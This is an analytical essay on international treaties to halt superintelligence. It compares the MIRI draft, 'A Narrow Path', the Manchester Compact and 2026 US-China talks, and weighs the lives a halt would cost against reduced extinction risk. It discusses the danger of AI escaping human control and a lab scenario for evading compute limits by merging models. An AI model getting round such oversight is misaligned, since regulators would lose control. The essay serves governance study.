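Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. They also hope that people worried about mass unemployment, misuse or geopolitical instability will support a halt, because it would reduce those risks too.

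Reluctance to stop alone is part of the difficulty. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but he owns an AI company and has indicated that the race to develop it would continue without him. A government that reasons the same way would refuse to pause by itself but might accept a treaty that bound its rivals.

### Six stages, and the steps taken so far

Scher and colleagues sketch a route from the present to their full agreement, which they describe as one hypothetical scenario.

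| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. Both countries begin tracking chips and studying verification. |
| 2 | Senior officials get secure channels. Each country confidentially reports its most consequential AI systems and data centres every year, and gives notice of large training runs. |
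| 3 | The two countries lead negotiations on the limits in the full agreement and test ways of checking how chips are used. |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect. |
| 5 | Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. |
| 6 | The world builds superintelligence safely. |

By December 2026 the two governments had taken a few of the steps in the first two stages. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

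In November, President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first applies it to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions". A drone's choice of target would be a military decision but perhaps not a major military action.

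These steps require little, since neither country has to stop anything or show the other its data centres. Neither summit is reported to have produced an agreement to give notice of training runs or a promise about cyberattacks. The promise looks especially far off, because Bessent also complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

The official name of the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading. The White House now calls all AI "super intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one calls the talks the "AI Dialogue". Anyone negotiating from the MIRI draft would need a different word or a precise definition, because a ban on superintelligence in the White House's sense would ban all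 AI.

### Washington and Beijing on binding limits

The American government currently rejects a binding international limit on AI development, which all these texts propose. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump favored at least minimum guardrails, but the two leaders did not discuss what these would be. Trump also ruled out strong regulation.

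Xi sounds closer to the drafters. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, repeating an appeal he had made at the White House in September. But a government can support human control in principle while training the largest models it can. In these reports, Xi does not propose a ceiling on training or offer to admit inspectors.

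### What each country would give up

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their agreement, including the loss of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. Bessent would probably see the loss of that lead as reason enough to reject the agreement, since he has said that American laboratories must keep it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

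The agreement would not immediately erase the American lead, because American companies could keep using their best private models. But the United States could no longer use its larger supply of advanced chips to extend that lead. It would also have to open its data centres and training code to Chinese inspectors. In return, American inspectors would get the same access in China, which would be much more valuable to a US government that feared a secret Chinese project than to one that expected to win the race anyway.

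China would have to admit American inspectors to its chip factories and might have to accept a cap on production just as it is trying to build its own industry. Its companies would also be stuck behind the best American models. But the United States could no longer pull further ahead, and China would have an equal vote on the Executive Council.

China might also get better chips under the MIRI agreement, which generally lets members sell AI chips to one another. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can now buy is the second-tier H200, and only under licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disagreement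 over chips remained unresolved after the summit.

The draft permits these sales but does not require them, so the United States could apparently sign the agreement and keep its export controls. China would presumably want a firmer promise, and even then the chips may not do much to persuade it. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it developed its own alternatives, which suggests that it may value independence more than access.

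Both countries would give up less at first under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, though the United States, being ahead, would probably be the first to have a model paused.

### Chinese politics and *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators that are independent of politicians and could dissolve companies in extreme cases. The critic who examined the plan from China's point of view, at an event co-hosted by ControlAI, argued that such independence is unrealistic there because the ruling party, local officials and favoured companies can all put pressure on a regulator. The regulator might begin by overlooking small breaches and end up ignoring a project approaching superintelligence.

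Enforcement would also depend heavily on local governments, which reward their officials for growth and investment. The critic draws a comparison with China's clean-air plan of 2013 to 2017, when officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province that was proud of its AI company might delay inspections or selectively pass information to the national regulator.

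Companies could also evade the rules. In one of the critic's scenarios, a laboratory uses grey-market chips to train several models below the compute threshold, passes a basic audit and then merges the models into a much more capable one. The critic expects the Chinese government to have less reason to comply as it learns to make advanced chips, because it will depend less on foreign suppliers. *A Narrow Path* leaves the problem of states breaking their promises to a later phase, and the critic thinks it should offer states reasons to comply from the beginning.

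The critic still thinks China could be a workable partner, and suspects the United States and the leading AI companies may be the bigger obstacle at present. The critic suggests China's civil nuclear industry as a model. International inspectors there work alongside two Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries, so competence and outside checks make up for the lack of independence. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement and offer equipment and training to local authorities, which would also let outsiders see what those authorities were doing. It could also use the Party committees already inside Chinese technology companies. To keep the national government interested, it could offer access to markets and chips, and a senior role in GUARD, the plan's joint laboratory.

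Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, gave the critic feedback on an early version. The criticism applies less to the MIRI agreement, because American inspectors would check declared Chinese training runs themselves instead of having to trust a Chinese regulator. The clean-air example is also more encouraging than it first appears, because enforcement improved once the central government made it a priority. Regulators face political pressure in the United States too, where Trump in 2025 ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review.

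### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has come closer than Trump to accepting the drafters' account of the danger. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world could be approaching a point where AI improves itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

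- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not include a halt, a limit on training compute, a count of chips, inspections of one country by another, or penalties. The second and third guardrails resemble the incident reports and audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but they do not include the power to order a pause.

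The first guardrail would be far more demanding if governments applied it strictly. The day before Burnham spoke, the directors of AISI wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks. They said there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). A government that demanded such assurance before allowing training would therefore have to stop frontier development. Burnham did not propose this, and the announcement does not specify what should happen to a model that falls short.

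Burnham's response is some evidence against the drafters' hope that leaders who understand the danger will want a halt. The prime minister had read AISI's warning and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, but still asked for standards and openness. He may be asking for what other governments might accept, since the G20 works by consensus and the United States or China could block anything stronger. Some legislators want more, and bills introduced that autumn in Britain and the United States would ban superintelligence within their own borders.

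AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet there for the fourth time in 2026.

### The benefits of going ahead

Some people would oppose these treaties even if every government were ready to sign, because a halt would delay advances in medicine and science and make the world poorer. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Scher and colleagues cite the essay as an example of a plan to race ahead while slowing opponents. Amodei also puts the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, so a person can take the danger seriously and still want to go ahead.

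For people who die during a halt, the delay is permanent. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a halt of twenty years would cost 120 million lives. A rough calculation shows how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save as many people as it cost:

required reduction in risk = lives lost through delay ÷ people alive today

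With 8.3 billion people alive, the results are as follows.

| Share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent | Five-year halt | Twenty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.04 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |
| 10 per cent | 0.4 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| All | 3.6 percentage points | 14.5 percentage points |

On moderate assumptions about the benefits of superintelligence, a halt is worthwhile if it removes even a modest part of a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing and nearly every disease could accept that estimate and still oppose a twenty-year halt, but only if they counted just the people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives their lives much weight will find the case for a halt far stronger.

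The calculation overstates what a halt would give up, because it assumes that the benefits would otherwise arrive at once. It may also overstate what a halt achieves, since a halt has to reduce the risk, not just delay it. If researchers learned little about alignment during the halt, the world would have given up the benefits and still face the same danger.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI and that bans are usually a poor way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that today's models and new specialised systems would remain available. A specialised model for finding drugs could continue under the agreement, but the benefits Amodei forecasts would come from general systems that could do most of a scientist's work, and the agreement is designed to prevent those systems.

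Their comparison with nuclear safety, where regulators tolerate far smaller risks, is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is too speculative to regulate. It is less persuasive to someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence, because a safer nuclear plant still produces electricity, whereas a halt gives up any benefits of superintelligence while the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues answer that the benefits are postponed, since the final stage of their plan is to build superintelligence safely.

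Another objection is that society usually copes with dangerous technology by building defences and adapting. Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt they would be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may favour the attacker permanently. Others may eventually favour the defender but give attackers a head start, for example if AI can break into critical computer systems before anyone has secured them all. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead depends on the more hopeful view that better AI in friendly hands is the best protection. A halt would deny new tools to defenders as well as attackers, and attackers could keep using existing models.
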